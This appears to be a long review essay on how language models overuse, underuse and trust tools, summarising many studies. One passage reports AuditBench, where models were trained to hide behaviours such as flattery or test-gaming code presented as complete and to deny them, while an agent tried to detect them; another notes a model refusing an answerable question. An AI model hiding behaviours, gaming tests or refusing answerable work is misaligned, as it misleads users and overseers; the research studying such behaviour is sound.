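A tool can do harm even when the model doesn't call it. In *When Tools Get in the Way*, Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) wrote 500 pairs of questions across ten subjects, with one tool for each subject. One question in each pair needs the tool, such as a request to convert 100 US dollars to euros. The other doesn't, such as a request for the euro's currency code. Six models answered the questions that don't need the tool, both with and without it available, and the prompt didn't tell them to use or avoid it.

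| Model | Correct, no tool available | Correct, unneeded tool available | Called the unneeded tool | Called the tool when needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 99.4% | 23.4% | 7.8% | 85.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.6% | 59.4% | 19.4% | 99.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8% | 65.6% | 26.0% | 98.2% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 95.8% | 94.6% | 2.4% | 94.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 99.6% | 100.0% | 16.0% | 99.6% |
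| Llama 3.3 70B | 94.8% | 38.0% | 76.0% | 100.0% |

The six models together answered 98.2% of the questions correctly without a tool and 63.5% with an unneeded one. They called the unneeded tool 25% of the time on average and failed to call a needed one only 4% of the time, the reverse of the pattern in *ToolFailBench*.

Flash-Lite lost 76 points of accuracy on these questions but called the tool on only 7.8% of them, so needless calls don't explain most of its lost answers. Without a tool, it correctly identified an anemometer, which measures wind speed, but with a weather tool available, it replied that it could only provide weather information. Such a reply is neither overuse nor underuse, because the model doesn't call the tool and doesn't need it. A test that checks only whether a model avoids calling irrelevant tools would count this reply as a success, so the 80.2% that Zeng and colleagues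 report for leading models may include some unhelpful refusals.

Of the 1,056 answers lost when the tool became available, 410 came back when the model had already used the tool earlier in the conversation for a question that needed it, but 232 other answers were lost. A short instruction saying that tools are optional and don't limit what the model may answer restored many of the lost answers, but it also made GPT-OSS 20B less likely to call the tool when needed. Each model was asked each question only once per condition, and Gemini 2.5 Flash graded the answers, including its own. But grading errors are unlikely to explain a fall from 99% to 23%, since the same grader marked both sets of answers.

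*From Proof to Program* (Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, ACL 2026) tested seven models on 1,000 competition mathematics problems for which Python code helps but isn't enough. With their vendors' own code tools, the models' average accuracy rose from 37.8% to 43.3%. OpenAI's o4-mini gained the most, 19.3 percentage points.

The researchers then took problems with correct answers and had GPT-5 compare the reasoning in solutions written with and without the tool. On average, it preferred the solution without the tool 52.4% of the time. A typical fault in the tool-assisted solutions was running code over many cases and treating the pattern as a proof. But GPT-5 preferred the tool-assisted solutions of Claude Opus 4 (58.6%) and, narrowly, those of o4-mini, the model with the largest gain in accuracy. With the tool, o4-mini still did worse on other measures, including the share of a reference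 solution's steps that it left out.

Fatahi Bayat and colleagues also checked 70 suspicious solutions by hand and found the fault in 54.3%. They chose the solutions most likely to have it, so 54.3% isn't the rate for tool use in general. These tool calls were mostly worthwhile for a user who only needs the numerical answer, but the weaker reasoning matters to someone who needs a proof or wants to check the work.

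*ReVision* (2026) reports similarly mixed results for questions about images. Across 11,572 questions, tools raised Qwen3.5-397B's accuracy on all six benchmarks, but the model answered some questions correctly without tools and incorrectly with them.

### Why the studies disagree

The same model can appear to overuse tools in one test and underuse them in another. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, called a tool on 98% of Soni's control tasks and about once per simple problem in Zeng and colleagues' test. But in Cheng and colleagues' test, it made only about a quarter of the calculator calls it needed.

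Task difficulty explains some of this, because a test can detect only the errors its tasks allow. Only 59 of the 1,319 GSM8K problems were complex for GPT-5.2, so nearly every call it made there counted as overuse. Bronder's 512 trials all needed a call, so they could reveal underuse but not overuse. The controls matter just as much. Soni's are conceptual questions that don't resemble requests for data, while those of Paturi and colleagues are close to the tool's subject, which makes a needless call more likely.

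Skipping a tool call does less harm when the model has a good chance of guessing the answer. In *ToolFailBench*, a model that answers from memory is almost certain to be wrong. Pathirage and Srijomkwan's news questions are multiple choice, and some were easier to guess. Without search, GPT-5 mini attempted 101 of them and got 72% of those right. Both tests count a skipped call against the model in most cases.

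The same behaviour can count as overuse or underuse, depending on how necessity is defined. Suppose a model solves a problem in three attempts out of four. Zeng and colleagues would normally class the problem as simple, so calling the tool would be overuse. Under Cheng and colleagues' ten-run test, the problem would very probably count as needing the tool, so not calling it would be underuse. Soni and Paturi and colleagues use fixed labels, so their tests mostly leave out such borderline problems.

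The studies also prompt models differently. Soni tells models to call a tool for specific values but not for concepts. Pathirage and Srijomkwan discourage most of their models from searching, and Paturi and colleagues neither encourage nor discourage tool use. No study here tests the same models on the same tasks under all three kinds of instruction, so the results don't show how much of the disagreement comes from the prompts.

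The choice of models also affects any average. Zeng and colleagues include four models that other researchers had trained with reinforcement learning to solve mathematics with code. These averaged 1.42 calls per simple problem, compared with 0.53 for the leading commercial and open models. The two Llama models would likewise dominate an average of needless calls in *ToolFailBench*.

### Frontier models and small open models

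None of these studies covers the developers' current top models, such as Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra. The closest evidence comes from somewhat older commercial models, which show moderate to low underuse. In *ToolFailBench*, the five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI skipped 12% to 19% of the required tool calls, despite an instruction to make them.

Models skip searches less often when the task is plainly a lookup. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) asked three models to write bibliography entries for scientific papers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 searched for 99.9% of the entries, Gemini 3 Flash for 97.6% and GPT-5 for 94.7%. GPT-5 didn't search for 49 entries, 48 of them for popular papers, and was 85.1% accurate on those 49. Whether those skips count as underuse depends on how much a wrong citation matters. For recent papers, all three models searched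 more than 97% of the time but were only 65% accurate, so searching more often could hardly have helped.

The evidence on overuse in commercial models is more mixed. They almost never call tools for textbook questions when the prompt tells them not to, but they call them more often in mathematics, when a tool is related to the subject, or when none of the tools fits.

The highest rates of underuse come mostly from open models. Cheng and colleagues' four models, none larger than 8 billion parameters, missed 24% to 75% of the calculator calls they needed. *Enabling Extensible Embodied Capabilities with Tools* (2026), which covers tasks in physical or simulated surroundings, found that some open models recognised only 31% of the cases that needed a tool. Stronger models selected 97% to 99% of the required tools in tasks that needed several, but often added unnecessary ones. Mistral Small, a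 commercial product, also had a very high rate of underuse. Bronder used replays to test whether the missing evidence would have changed the answer, but only for Qwen3-32B.

For newer frontier models, researchers have published the number of tool calls made but have seldom measured how many the models needed. In *FrontierFinance* (2026), a test of financial research, GPT 5.6 Sol made 46.3 tool calls per question and Claude Fable 5 made 16.6. Claude scored slightly higher, 49.2% against 46.8%. GPT 5.6 Sol may have made many needless calls, or it may have needed more calls to reach a similar score. Finding out which would require running both models on the same questions with fewer calls.

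## Do larger or more deliberate models use tools less than small, fast ones?

One hypothesis about skipped tool calls is that a large model weighs using a tool against many other considerations, while a small, fast model follows the prompt. If so, the large model should call the same tool less often on the same task. A plain instruction to use the tool should also be enough for the small model but not always for the large one.

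The closest published claim is narrower than this question. *LOMEKWI* (Klein-Seetharaman, Wang and Xu, 2026) argues that as models become more capable, they increasingly solve problems by hand and stop trying out the tools they have. It does not claim that small models follow instructions more reliably.

The hypothesis also treats size, the amount of thinking and the effort setting as one thing, but each needs its own evidence.

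### A game with a hidden tool

Klein-Seetharaman and colleagues tested whether models build a useful tool without being told to. In their game, a model has to open 9 to 11 locked doors with a limited number of actions. Examining a door takes one action and drops the key to a random door, along with one of two to four types of shard. Opening a door with its key takes another action. A model can win this way, but it collects many duplicate keys.

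The instructions don't mention the better method, which is to combine one particular pair of shard types into a machine that produces the key to any door it is used on. With ten doors and four shard types, finding every key by examining doors and then opening them takes 39 actions on average, and the budget is 47. A model that sticks to this method runs out of actions about one time in five. Building the machine takes no more than about 32 actions on average and almost always leaves enough actions to finish.

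The researchers split the chance of winning into parts:

success = C × R × E + G

C (curiosity) is the chance that the model at some point holds both of the shard types it needs. R (recognition) is the chance that it builds the machine once it holds them. E (efficiency) is the chance that it opens every door once it has the machine, and G is the chance that it wins without the machine. A model might fail to build the machine because it never found the parts (low C) or because it had them but never put them together (low R).

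Each model played 180 games, 20 in each of nine versions. Larger models generally won more often, but Claude Opus 4.8 built the machine less often than Claude Haiku 4.5, and Qwen3.5-27B built it less often than Qwen3.5-4B. Curiosity and efficiency generally rose with size, so the drop in building came from recognition. In a variant where the machine takes two stages to build, Opus and Sonnet again did much worse than Haiku at the first stage.

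The three Claude models come from different generations (Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8), and Anthropic doesn't publish their sizes, so differences in training could explain the result. The Qwen trend is based on three models. The researchers left four others out of the breakdown because they built the machine so rarely. These included the smallest Qwen3.5, so small models weren't better at this in general.

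Discovering a tool is also different from calling one that a developer offers and describes, because a model in this game isn't told that combining shards might be useful. Since no instruction mentions the machine, the game can't be used to test whether small models are more likely to follow instructions.

### Long division with unlabelled tools

The second experiment by Klein-Seetharaman and colleagues is closer to ordinary tool use. Models had to divide numbers of 8 to 16 digits and could call any of 4 to 20 tools, with names such as `tool_a` and `tool_x`. Every tool had the same description, which said only that calling it might or might not help. One tool was supposed to return the answer.

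During the runs, every tool returned "no result". The researchers then calculated how often the model would have found the answer if each tool in turn had been the working one. This saves a lot of computing, but it inflates the number of calls, because a model that had found a working tool would have stopped. In a second condition, the prompt added that exactly one of the tools could solve the problem.

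These are the results for the Qwen3.5 family, with thinking off:

| Model | Calls per problem | Found the working tool | Found it when told that one exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 3.1 | 29% | 42% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 1.0 | 10% | 28% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.5 | 5% | 24% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.2 | 2% | 60% |

Without the hint, the 2B model called at least one tool on 66% of the problems and the 27B model on 14%. This is the clearest published case of tool calls falling with size within one model family, but most of the drop was harmless. The 27B model solved 157 of its 180 problems without tools, while the 2B model solved 35 that way, and overall success rose from 46% for the 2B model to 88% for the 27B. A model that can do the division itself has little reason to try up to 20 unexplained tools.

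Qwen3-32B is a better example of underuse because it needed a tool, had one and rarely called it. It solved none of its 180 problems by hand and would have found the working tool only 6% of the time, compared with 93% for Qwen3-8B. Qwen2.5 had a similar but smaller drop, from 72% at 3B to about 15% at 14B and 32B. But the Qwen3 results rise and fall between sizes, so they don't show a steady effect of size.

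In the Qwen3.5 family, the hint had its largest effect on the 27B model, whose calls rose from 0.2 to 5.6 per problem. The model still solved 119 problems by hand, so it often tried tools as well as doing the division. Qwen3-32B went from 6% to 85%. The large models made many calls when the prompt gave reason to expect that one would help and few when it didn't, so they were not avoiding tools in general.

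The hint is information, not an instruction, so this isn't a direct test of obedience. It partly fits the first half of the hypothesis, since a model that weighs its options should respond to information about what a tool can do. But the sample transcripts show little sign of weighing. The 27B model typically wrote "Let me work this out directly" and started dividing, while the 2B model discussed the tools and wrote that it would "try them all".

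Klein-Seetharaman and colleagues think mid-sized models are in the worst position. Even with the hint, the 9B model made no tool call on 80 of 180 problems, though it was less able than the 27B model to solve them without tools. They attribute this to overconfidence, but their evidence is call counts and transcripts, and they did not manipulate the models' confidence.

### When fewer calls are the right choice

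By the decision rule, a model should call a tool less readily if the tool improves its accuracy less. Bellam (2026), in *How Much Do Structural Tools Help Small Coding Agents?*, measured how this gain changes with model size. Given a bug report and a code base to explore, each model ranked the functions it thought needed changing. An answer counted as correct if the first ten included every function that the real fix had changed.

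All the models could search the code for exact text, read files and list folders. In some runs, Bellam added a search by meaning and two tools based on a map of which parts of the code use one another. Nine open models attempted 500 tasks five times under each condition. Bellam fixed the hypotheses and tests in advance and registered them publicly before reading the main results, which makes it harder to pick out a favourable comparison afterwards. For the Qwen3 models, with thinking off, the extra tools had these effects:

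| Model | Correct with basic tools | Correct with extra tools | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1.3% | 7.2% | 5.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 8.9% | 16.6% | 7.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 11.4% | 21.4% | 10.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 15.7% | 22.5% | 6.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 28.2% | 35.4% | 7.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 28.9% | 31.4% | 2.6 |

The accuracy gain from extra tools was largest at 4B and smallest at 32B, where it fell just short of the registered standard of evidence. If errors are equally harmful for every model, a 10-point gain justifies about four times the resources that a 2.6-point gain does. Lower use of the extra tools at 32B than at 4B could therefore be appropriate.

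Bellam also ran a placebo condition, in which the extra tools looked the same but returned random code. Most models were about as accurate as with the basic tools alone, and two small models did worse. So the gain came from the information the real tools returned, not from having more tools to call.

The gain shrank mainly because the larger model already did better with basic tools alone. With those tools, Qwen3-32B's search results included all the code that needed changing in 63% of runs, compared with 37% for the 4B model and 27% for the 1.7B model. The extra tools raised these shares to 70%, 61% and 51%.

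Small models would have gained even more if they had made better use of their search results. In a follow-up experiment, Bellam inserted a search result that listed the correct functions among distractors. This raised accuracy by 21 points for the 32B model, 16 for the 4B model and only 7 for the 1.7B model, although the smaller models had more room to improve. A small model may therefore call a tool more often than a large one and still benefit less from each useful result.

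The 32B model's small gain also depended on the harness. When Bellam replaced the basic tools with a plain command line, the 32B model found the right code much less often without the extra tools, and adding them raised its accuracy by 10 points. How much a model needs a tool can therefore vary from one product to another.

The study varied which tools were available and did not count missed tool calls, so it gives no underuse rate for any model size. It covers only Python code and models with up to 32 billion parameters.

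### Needed calls within model families

Several of the studies described earlier tested a larger and a smaller model from the same family on tasks that needed a tool. Rearranging their results gives a more direct test of the size hypothesis. The figures are the share of needed calls that each model made:

| Study and task | Smaller or cheaper model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues, arithmetic | Qwen3-4B: 30% | Qwen3-8B: 76% |
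| Cheng and colleagues, arithmetic | Llama-3.2-3B: 25% | Llama-3.1-8B: 26% |
| Cheng and colleagues, facts | Qwen3-4B: 40% | Qwen3-8B: 32% |
| Cheng and colleagues, facts | Llama-3.2-3B: 26% | Llama-3.1-8B: 43% |
| Soni, professional lookups | Claude Haiku 4.5: 81% | Claude Sonnet 4.5: 84% |
| Soni, professional lookups | Qwen2.5-32B: 88% | Qwen2.5-72B: 81% |
| Soni, professional lookups | Llama-3.1-8B: 79% | Llama-3.1-70B: 76% |
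| Paturi and colleagues, mixed subjects | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite: 86% | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 98% |

The larger model made more of the needed calls in four of the eight comparisons and fewer in three, and the two were almost level in one. The largest difference was on arithmetic, and it goes against the hypothesis that larger models use tools less. Of the two Qwen3 models, one made more of the needed calls on arithmetic and the other made more on facts, which size alone can't explain.

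None of these comparisons is conclusive. In the tests by Cheng and colleagues, the questions that need the tool differ by model, so the larger model's set is usually harder. The two Llama models in those tests also come from different releases. Soni and Paturi and colleagues gave every model the same tasks, and the results were split two against two.

### Thinking can replace a call or lead to one

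A model that reasons before it acts can try to work out the answer itself instead of calling a tool. In *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) gave open models 504 multiple-choice questions about molecules, such as how many atoms other than hydrogen a molecule has, and tools that computed the answers exactly. Qwen3-8B clearly needed the tools, since it was right 52% of the time when it reasoned in writing without them, while models that called them were right 97% to 100% of the time.

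Qwen3-8B called a tool on 84% of these questions with its thinking mode off. The researchers report that with the mode on, it "reasons instead of calling in most episodes". They leave explaining this to future work.

Reasoning in text can displace a tool call even with thinking mode off. On one question, Qwen3-8B called the atom-counting tool and answered correctly under four wordings of the prompt. Under the fifth, it counted the atoms in text, reached its token limit before calling the tool, and answered incorrectly. The main molecule runs allowed only 256 tokens per question, which a model in thinking mode could easily use up, so the limit may explain some of the missing calls. With thinking off, quadrupling the limit barely changed how often the model called a tool.

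The call format also affected how often the model called tools. In the main runs, Qwen3-8B wrote each call as a line of ordinary text. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski let it use the call format from its training, again with thinking off, its call rate rose from 84% to 100%. Larger models didn't use tools less in this study either. The Qwen3 models of 14B and above called tools under nearly every wording, more consistently than the 4B and 8B models.

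Thinking has the opposite effect in at least one commercial model. According to Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Sonnet 5*, that model is less likely to call tools or consider searching when thinking is off, so developers who rely on tool calls in that mode should add an explicit reminder to the system prompt. Anthropic doesn't give figures for the size of the difference.

The two findings are compatible if the effect depends on the kind of task. A model can try to count atoms in its thinking, though it may make a mistake. Thinking can help with the question about the library's current version only by leading the model to search. This explanation is a guess, because the two models also differ in training and no one has run both on the same set of calculations and lookups.

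Bellam's results fit the idea that thinking can partly substitute for tools. With thinking on, the extra tools raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy by 5.2 points, about half the gain with thinking off. Qwen3-14B's gain was also smaller with thinking on (4.8 points, compared with 7.3), but that difference could be due to chance. If thinking makes a tool less useful, a thinking model can reasonably call it less often.

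### Low effort means fewer calls in large and small models

The effort setting has a more consistent effect, in the opposite direction from the hypothesis. According to Anthropic, Sonnet 5 uses tools substantially more at the high and extra-high levels in coding and in searches that take many steps. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 4.8* describes the same pattern for that model. So if "deliberate" means running at high effort, deliberate models call tools more.

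Low effort can reduce tool use even in models near the top of the range. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* warns that, at low effort, Fable 5.1 is less likely than its predecessor, Fable 5, to call a search tool and more likely to answer from memory. Its simplest remedy is to raise the effort level for turns that need a search. Anthropic gives a similar warning about Haiku 5.5, at the small end of the range, so a developer who finds that a large model skips searches should check the effort setting before blaming the model's size.

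The effort setting changes both thinking and tool calls, so the effect of thinking alone is hard to isolate. According to Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 5.5 migration guide*, lowering the effort level on Haiku 5.5 reduces thinking and can remove it altogether on simple requests. If the model searches less at a lower level, the cause could be the shorter thinking or a learned habit of making fewer calls at that level.

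Setting two models to the same level does not make them comparable. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5* states that the level names don't stand for the same amount of thinking in different models. Opus 5.5 tends to think more per turn than Opus 5 at the same level, and at medium it matches or beats Opus 5 at high on coding and office work. For Sonnet 5, Anthropic recommends matching models by the length of their thinking rather than by level name when comparing them.

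### Default habits change between generations

The best-known statement in favour of the hypothesis is Anthropic's, that Opus 4.8 has "a tendency to favor reasoning over tool calls". Anthropic adds that this gives better results in most cases. If so, Opus 4.8 doesn't need most of the calls it leaves out. But Anthropic publishes no data with the claim, and "most cases" allows for some in which the model should have called a tool. For those, Anthropic suggests a higher effort level or a prompt that explains when and how to use the tool.

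Not all Opus models underuse tools as Opus 4.8 does. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* warns that Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 may call tools too often when a prompt contains forceful wording written for older models. Opus 4.6 also explores more than earlier models before it starts on a task. By Opus 4.8, Anthropic was advising developers on how to get the model to use tools more. Anthropic doesn't disclose whether model size changed between these versions, but a change in training is at least as likely to explain the difference.

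Other newer models use tools more than the models they followed. Sonnet 5 calls tools more readily than Sonnet 4.6, its predecessor in the same tier. OpenAI's *GPT-5.2 Prompting Guide* reports that GPT-5.2 takes more tool actions in interactive work than GPT-5.1. These changes suggest that greater ability does not always reduce tool use.

Anthropic's lists of behaviour differences for its newest Claude models include search for Haiku 5.5, compared with Haiku 4.5, and tool use in chat for Sonnet 5.5, compared with Sonnet 5. The list for Fable 5.2 mentions neither, although the list for Fable 5.1 included searching at low effort. The omission may mean the problem has become smaller, but it is weak evidence because the list covers only differences between models.

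Default settings also complicate the comparison. Thinking is off by default in Opus 4.8, the larger model, and on by default in Sonnet 5, the smaller one, though developers can change either setting.

### Ability explains more than size

The evidence better fits the hypothesis that a model is less likely to call a tool for work it can attempt itself. Larger models can attempt more, so their call rate falls on tasks such as long division. By the same reasoning, it should not fall for lookups such as today's share price, which no model can work out. Soni tested lookups of this kind, and the larger model made slightly more of the needed calls in one model family and slightly fewer in two others.

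Models underuse tools on tasks they can attempt but can't do reliably. The risk is greatest for a model that produces plausible answers that are often wrong, since a model that can't divide at all has to try the tools and one that divides perfectly doesn't need them. The model size most at risk depends on the task. It might be 9B for long division and much larger for a difficult engineering calculation. On this view, large models can also underuse tools badly, but on harder tasks than small models do. No study has tested that prediction directly.

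The second half of the original hypothesis, that fast models do what they are told, has little support. Anthropic describes Opus 4.8 as following prompts literally, particularly at lower effort levels, and it describes the smaller Sonnet 5 in almost the same words. In the division experiment, adding one sentence about the tools changed the largest Qwen3.5 model's behaviour far more than the smallest one's. A large model may skip a tool because it was not clearly told to use it.

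### An experiment that separates size from need

None of these studies varies only model size while keeping the need for the tool constant. A suitable experiment would use a family of models that were released together and whose thinking can be turned on or off, such as Qwen3, which ranges from 0.6B to 32B. Commercial models are less suitable because their developers don't disclose their sizes. Requiring a tool call on Haiku 5.5 also turns off thinking, so measuring its accuracy with required calls would change both tool use and thinking.

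The researchers would first run each model many times on a large pool of tasks, both without the tool and with a required call. They could then pick tasks on which the tool improves every model's accuracy by about the same amount, such as tasks each model gets right 40% of the time alone and 95% of the time with the tool. Finally, they would offer the tool without requiring it and count the calls. They would need roughly 390 tasks per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the call rate from 50% to 40% between two model sizes, at the usual 5% significance level.

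Matching tasks in this way means that different models get different questions. The divisions that a 32B model gets right 40% of the time have longer numbers than those a 2B model gets right equally often, and the length itself may prompt a tool call. A second set of tasks can avoid this by asking every model for the same values from an invented database. No model has seen the database, so they all need the tool equally. But these questions make the need obvious, so they can't replace the first set.

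Each model would complete both sets with thinking on and off, and with enough tokens that thinking always leaves room for a tool call. Half of the runs would include a plain instruction to use the tool. Under the original hypothesis, the call rate should fall as model size increases on both sets, and the instruction should work less well on the larger models. If ability determines the call rate, the rate should stay about the same across sizes once the gain from the tool is equal.

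## Once a tool has answered, does the model use the answer?

On simple lookups such as Soni's, most models usually use the tool's result. In other settings, researchers have found models overriding correct results and accepting wrong ones.

### Correct results that models overrule

In *When to Trust Tools?*, Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026) examined open models that write and run Python code while working on mathematics problems. They used a language model to check more than 32,000 solutions for contradictions between a model's reasoning and the output of its code. Between 40% and 60% of the wrong solutions contained such a contradiction, and in more than half of these the model went with its own reasoning.

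Rejecting the code's answer can be sensible, because the code may have a bug. The researchers therefore separately counted the errors in which the code had returned the correct answer but the model gave a different one. These made up at least 15% of the errors for every combination of the four models and four problem sets. A model that solves 60% of the problems, which is typical of the larger models in the study, would make this kind of error on at least 6% of all problems.

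In one case, the model had to find a², where *a* is the smallest distance between the origin and the curve y = x²/2 − 9. The squared distance from the origin to a point on the curve is x² + (x²/2 − 9)². With u = x², this becomes u²/4 − 8u + 81, which has a minimum of 17 at u = 16. The model's own reasoning gave 18, which is the squared distance to the points where the curve crosses the horizontal axis. Its code returned 17, but the model answered 18 even though both numbers were in its context.

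The prompts may explain some of this. Xu and colleagues ran two of the models, SimpleTIR-7B and SimpleTIR-32B, with a prompt that describes code results as "only auxiliary" and allows the model to choose not to believe them.

Xu and colleagues' remedy, Adaptive Tool Trust Calibration, prompts the model either to accept each tool result or to reconsider its work. Software pauses the model after its code has run and computes the geometric mean of the probabilities of the most likely token at each position in the code. A few very uncertain tokens can pull this score down. If the score is at least 0.96, the software adds a sentence to the model's reasoning about believing the result. Otherwise, it adds one about improving the code or rethinking the approach. The score is a rough guide to whether to trust the result, because code tends to score higher when the reasoning before it is sound.

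Without further training, the method raised the average accuracy of eight models over five benchmarks by 4.1 to 7.5 percentage points. SimpleTIR-7B improved by 17 points on one benchmark, Minerva, but by only 1 to 3 points on each of the other four. The tests covered only code execution, so the method may not carry over to search.

### Wrong conclusions that models accept

In *Derivation Depth Exposes Reasoning Failures in Tool-Augmented Music Analysis*, Rajesh, Sethuraman and colleagues (2026) found the opposite behaviour. They tested five models that can process sound, including Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash. Each model received a report from a music-analysis tool and answered questions about short pieces, such as whether a piece moves to a major or a minor key. The pieces came in pairs with opposite answers, and a pair counted as correct only if the model got both right, so random guessing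 would score 25%.

When the report stated the conclusion, every model scored 100%. When the researchers reversed that conclusion, every model scored 0%, even when it could also listen to the piece.

But following a tool that is normally correct was a reasonable choice, because none of the models got more than 17% of the key-change pairs right from the sound alone. A test with 60 real guitar recordings is more worrying. The three open models could name the key from the sound 50% to 62% of the time, yet when given a wrong key, they repeated it in 33% to 100% of cases.

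### Conclusions that the model has to work out

Rajesh and colleagues also kept the musical facts the same and varied how much of the answer the model had to work out from the report. When the report gave the new key as "D major" instead of stating that it was major, the model only had to recognise that D major is a major key. This one step reduced the three open models' scores from 100% to between 57% and 81%. All three had classified every named key correctly when asked directly, so they could do this step but didn't always do it when answering from the report.

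When the report gave only the chord that leads into the new key, the open models scored between 0% and 26%. Gemini 2.5 Flash fell to 15%, while Gemini 3.6 Flash, which reasons before it answers, still scored 86%. Scoring by pairs makes these losses look larger than they would on single questions. A model that got both questions right in 57% of pairs could have answered up to 78% of the individual questions correctly.

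The researchers then read the internal activations of one open model, Qwen2.5-Omni, layer by layer. On the harder questions about a piece's key, they could not read the correct answer at any layer. On questions about whether a piece's opening section returns at the end, they could read it in a middle layer for 93% of the items, but it faded before the output. So a model can fail because it never reaches the right conclusion or because it doesn't carry that conclusion through to the output.

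This helps explain how models can follow a false report in one study and reject the output of correct code in another. The models followed music reports that answered the question directly, and they had no good answer of their own to compare with them. Code often returns only a number or an intermediate value, which the model must connect to the question, and by then its own reasoning may have produced a different answer. In the parabola case, the model had little left to work out from the 17, so its competing answer was probably the main reason it rejected the code's result.

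Models also sometimes accept a tool's answer when their own reasoning contains a different one. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) gave models single arithmetic problems and a tool that ran their code. With a working tool, six models averaged 99.8% accuracy, so models don't generally ignore correct calculations. When the researchers corrupted the tool's output, two Qwen3 models with thinking on accepted the wrong number in 19% and 39% of runs. In most of those runs (64% and 73%), their final reasoning had mentioned the correct value. Some of the difference from the SimpleTIR results may come from the prompts, since Yang and colleagues' prompt told models to use the tool, while the SimpleTIR prompt invited doubt. No one has tested the same models on the same problems under both kinds of prompt.

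### Evidence that agents find and don't use

Longer tasks leave more for the model to work out. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to have a hidden behaviour, such as flattering users, and to deny it when asked. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs when it could only chat with the model.

Adding one of three tools for sampling the model in other ways, such as forcing the first words of its reply, made no real difference (success rates were 34.5% to 35.0%). The underlying techniques did help when a second model wrote many varied inputs for the same tools and returned all the results, which raised the success rate to between 51.6% and 58.0%.

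Part of the problem was underuse, as the agent never called the text completion tool in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. But the agent also failed to interpret evidence it already had. In one case, the hidden behaviour was to write code that handles only the test cases and present it as a complete solution. A tool that analyses activations found features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and coding. In another, summaries described a model that grew steadily more enthusiastic during a conversation, and the agent mistook this for sycophancy.

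Some tools made the agent perform worse. One pushed the hidden-behaviour models towards honesty but often made them report faults they did not have. The agent followed these false leads and succeeded in only 22.3% of runs. These figures all come from one fairly small investigator model, and a stronger one might benefit more from the same tools.

Agents can also ignore explicit text if it isn't what they were looking for. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) placed complete solutions inside the environments where agents worked. In AppWorld, a test of everyday digital tasks, GPT-OSS-120B saw documentation for a command that "returns the complete solution to this task" in 97.54% of runs but called the command in only 0.53%. An agent might avoid such a command because using it resembles cheating, so this is weaker evidence than an ignored search result.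 On command-line tasks, the share of runs in which the model used the solution rose from 11% at low reasoning effort to 37% at high effort.

### Do larger models give way more or less?

Experiments on conflicts between memory and supplied text began before most models could call tools. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) extended a 2023 experiment to 31 models of up to 32 billion parameters. In a typical prompt, they told the model that the capital of Poland is London and then asked it for the capital of Poland. Larger models were more likely to answer Warsaw, with a rank correlation of 0.53 between size and reliance on memory. Part of the reason is that small models didn't know some of the facts, so they had no remembered answer to give instead of the false one.

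Several factors besides size also mattered. Post-training, which turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, reduced Qwen3's reliance on memory by 13 points on average but raised it by 21 points for the Instruct version of Mistral's Ministral-3. Rewording the question changed reliance on memory by up to 95 points. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026), how well a model had learned the particular fact also mattered. A Llama model followed text that contradicted its memory 85% of the time for the facts it had learned least well and 54% for those it had learned best.

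Yang and colleagues provide the best comparison for tools. They altered search results to give a plausible wrong answer, such as a former German chancellor in place of the current one, and changed calculations by a factor of up to two, sometimes with the wrong sign. The table covers only questions that each model answered correctly without the tool, and shows how often it switched to the altered answer:

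| Smaller → larger model | Altered search result | Altered calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 30B → 235B | 75.2% → 66.4% | 52.2% → 34.0% |
| Qwen3 with thinking, 30B → 235B | 38.5% → 44.1% | 37.0% → 17.0% |
| Gemma 4, 12B → 31B | 69.8% → 48.6% | 14.9% → 14.9% |
| GPT-OSS, 20B → 120B | 74.9% → 69.6% | 55.5% → 59.2% |
| GPT-5.4, nano → mini | 76.4% → 66.0% | 60.2% → 49.1% |

The larger model gave way less often in seven of the ten comparisons and more often in two. Thinking also made both Qwen3 models give way less often. Stronger models still have this problem. On a subset of 90 questions, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 abandoned 33% to 40% of the correct answers they had given without search.

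Wang and Vemuri (2026), in *When the Tool Decides*, found the reverse trend among small models. Their agents had to assign research papers to subject categories and could consult a separate prediction program. Agreement with the program rose from 60% for the 1.5B-parameter Qwen2.5 model to 98% for the 7B model. This increase was largely an improvement, because the program was clearly more accurate than even the 7B model working alone, and the 1.5B model mostly lost accuracy when it disagreed.

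So larger models tend to resist wrong results that they can contradict from their own knowledge, but they can still follow correct ones, contrary to the hypothesis about large models. *MemToC* (Varlamov, Zinnatullin and colleagues, 2026) tested both behaviors on 542 factual questions by controlling whether the tool's result was right. Four instruction-tuned models of 7 to 9 billion parameters followed a correct result that contradicted their memory 86% to 93% of the time, and a 70B Llama model did so 96% of the time. The 70B model also kept its own correct answer against a wrong result somewhat more often, in 21% of cases compared with 6.5% to 17.1% for the smaller models. It is a single model from a newer generation, so size may not be the cause of these differences.

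### Why models shouldn't always defer to the tool

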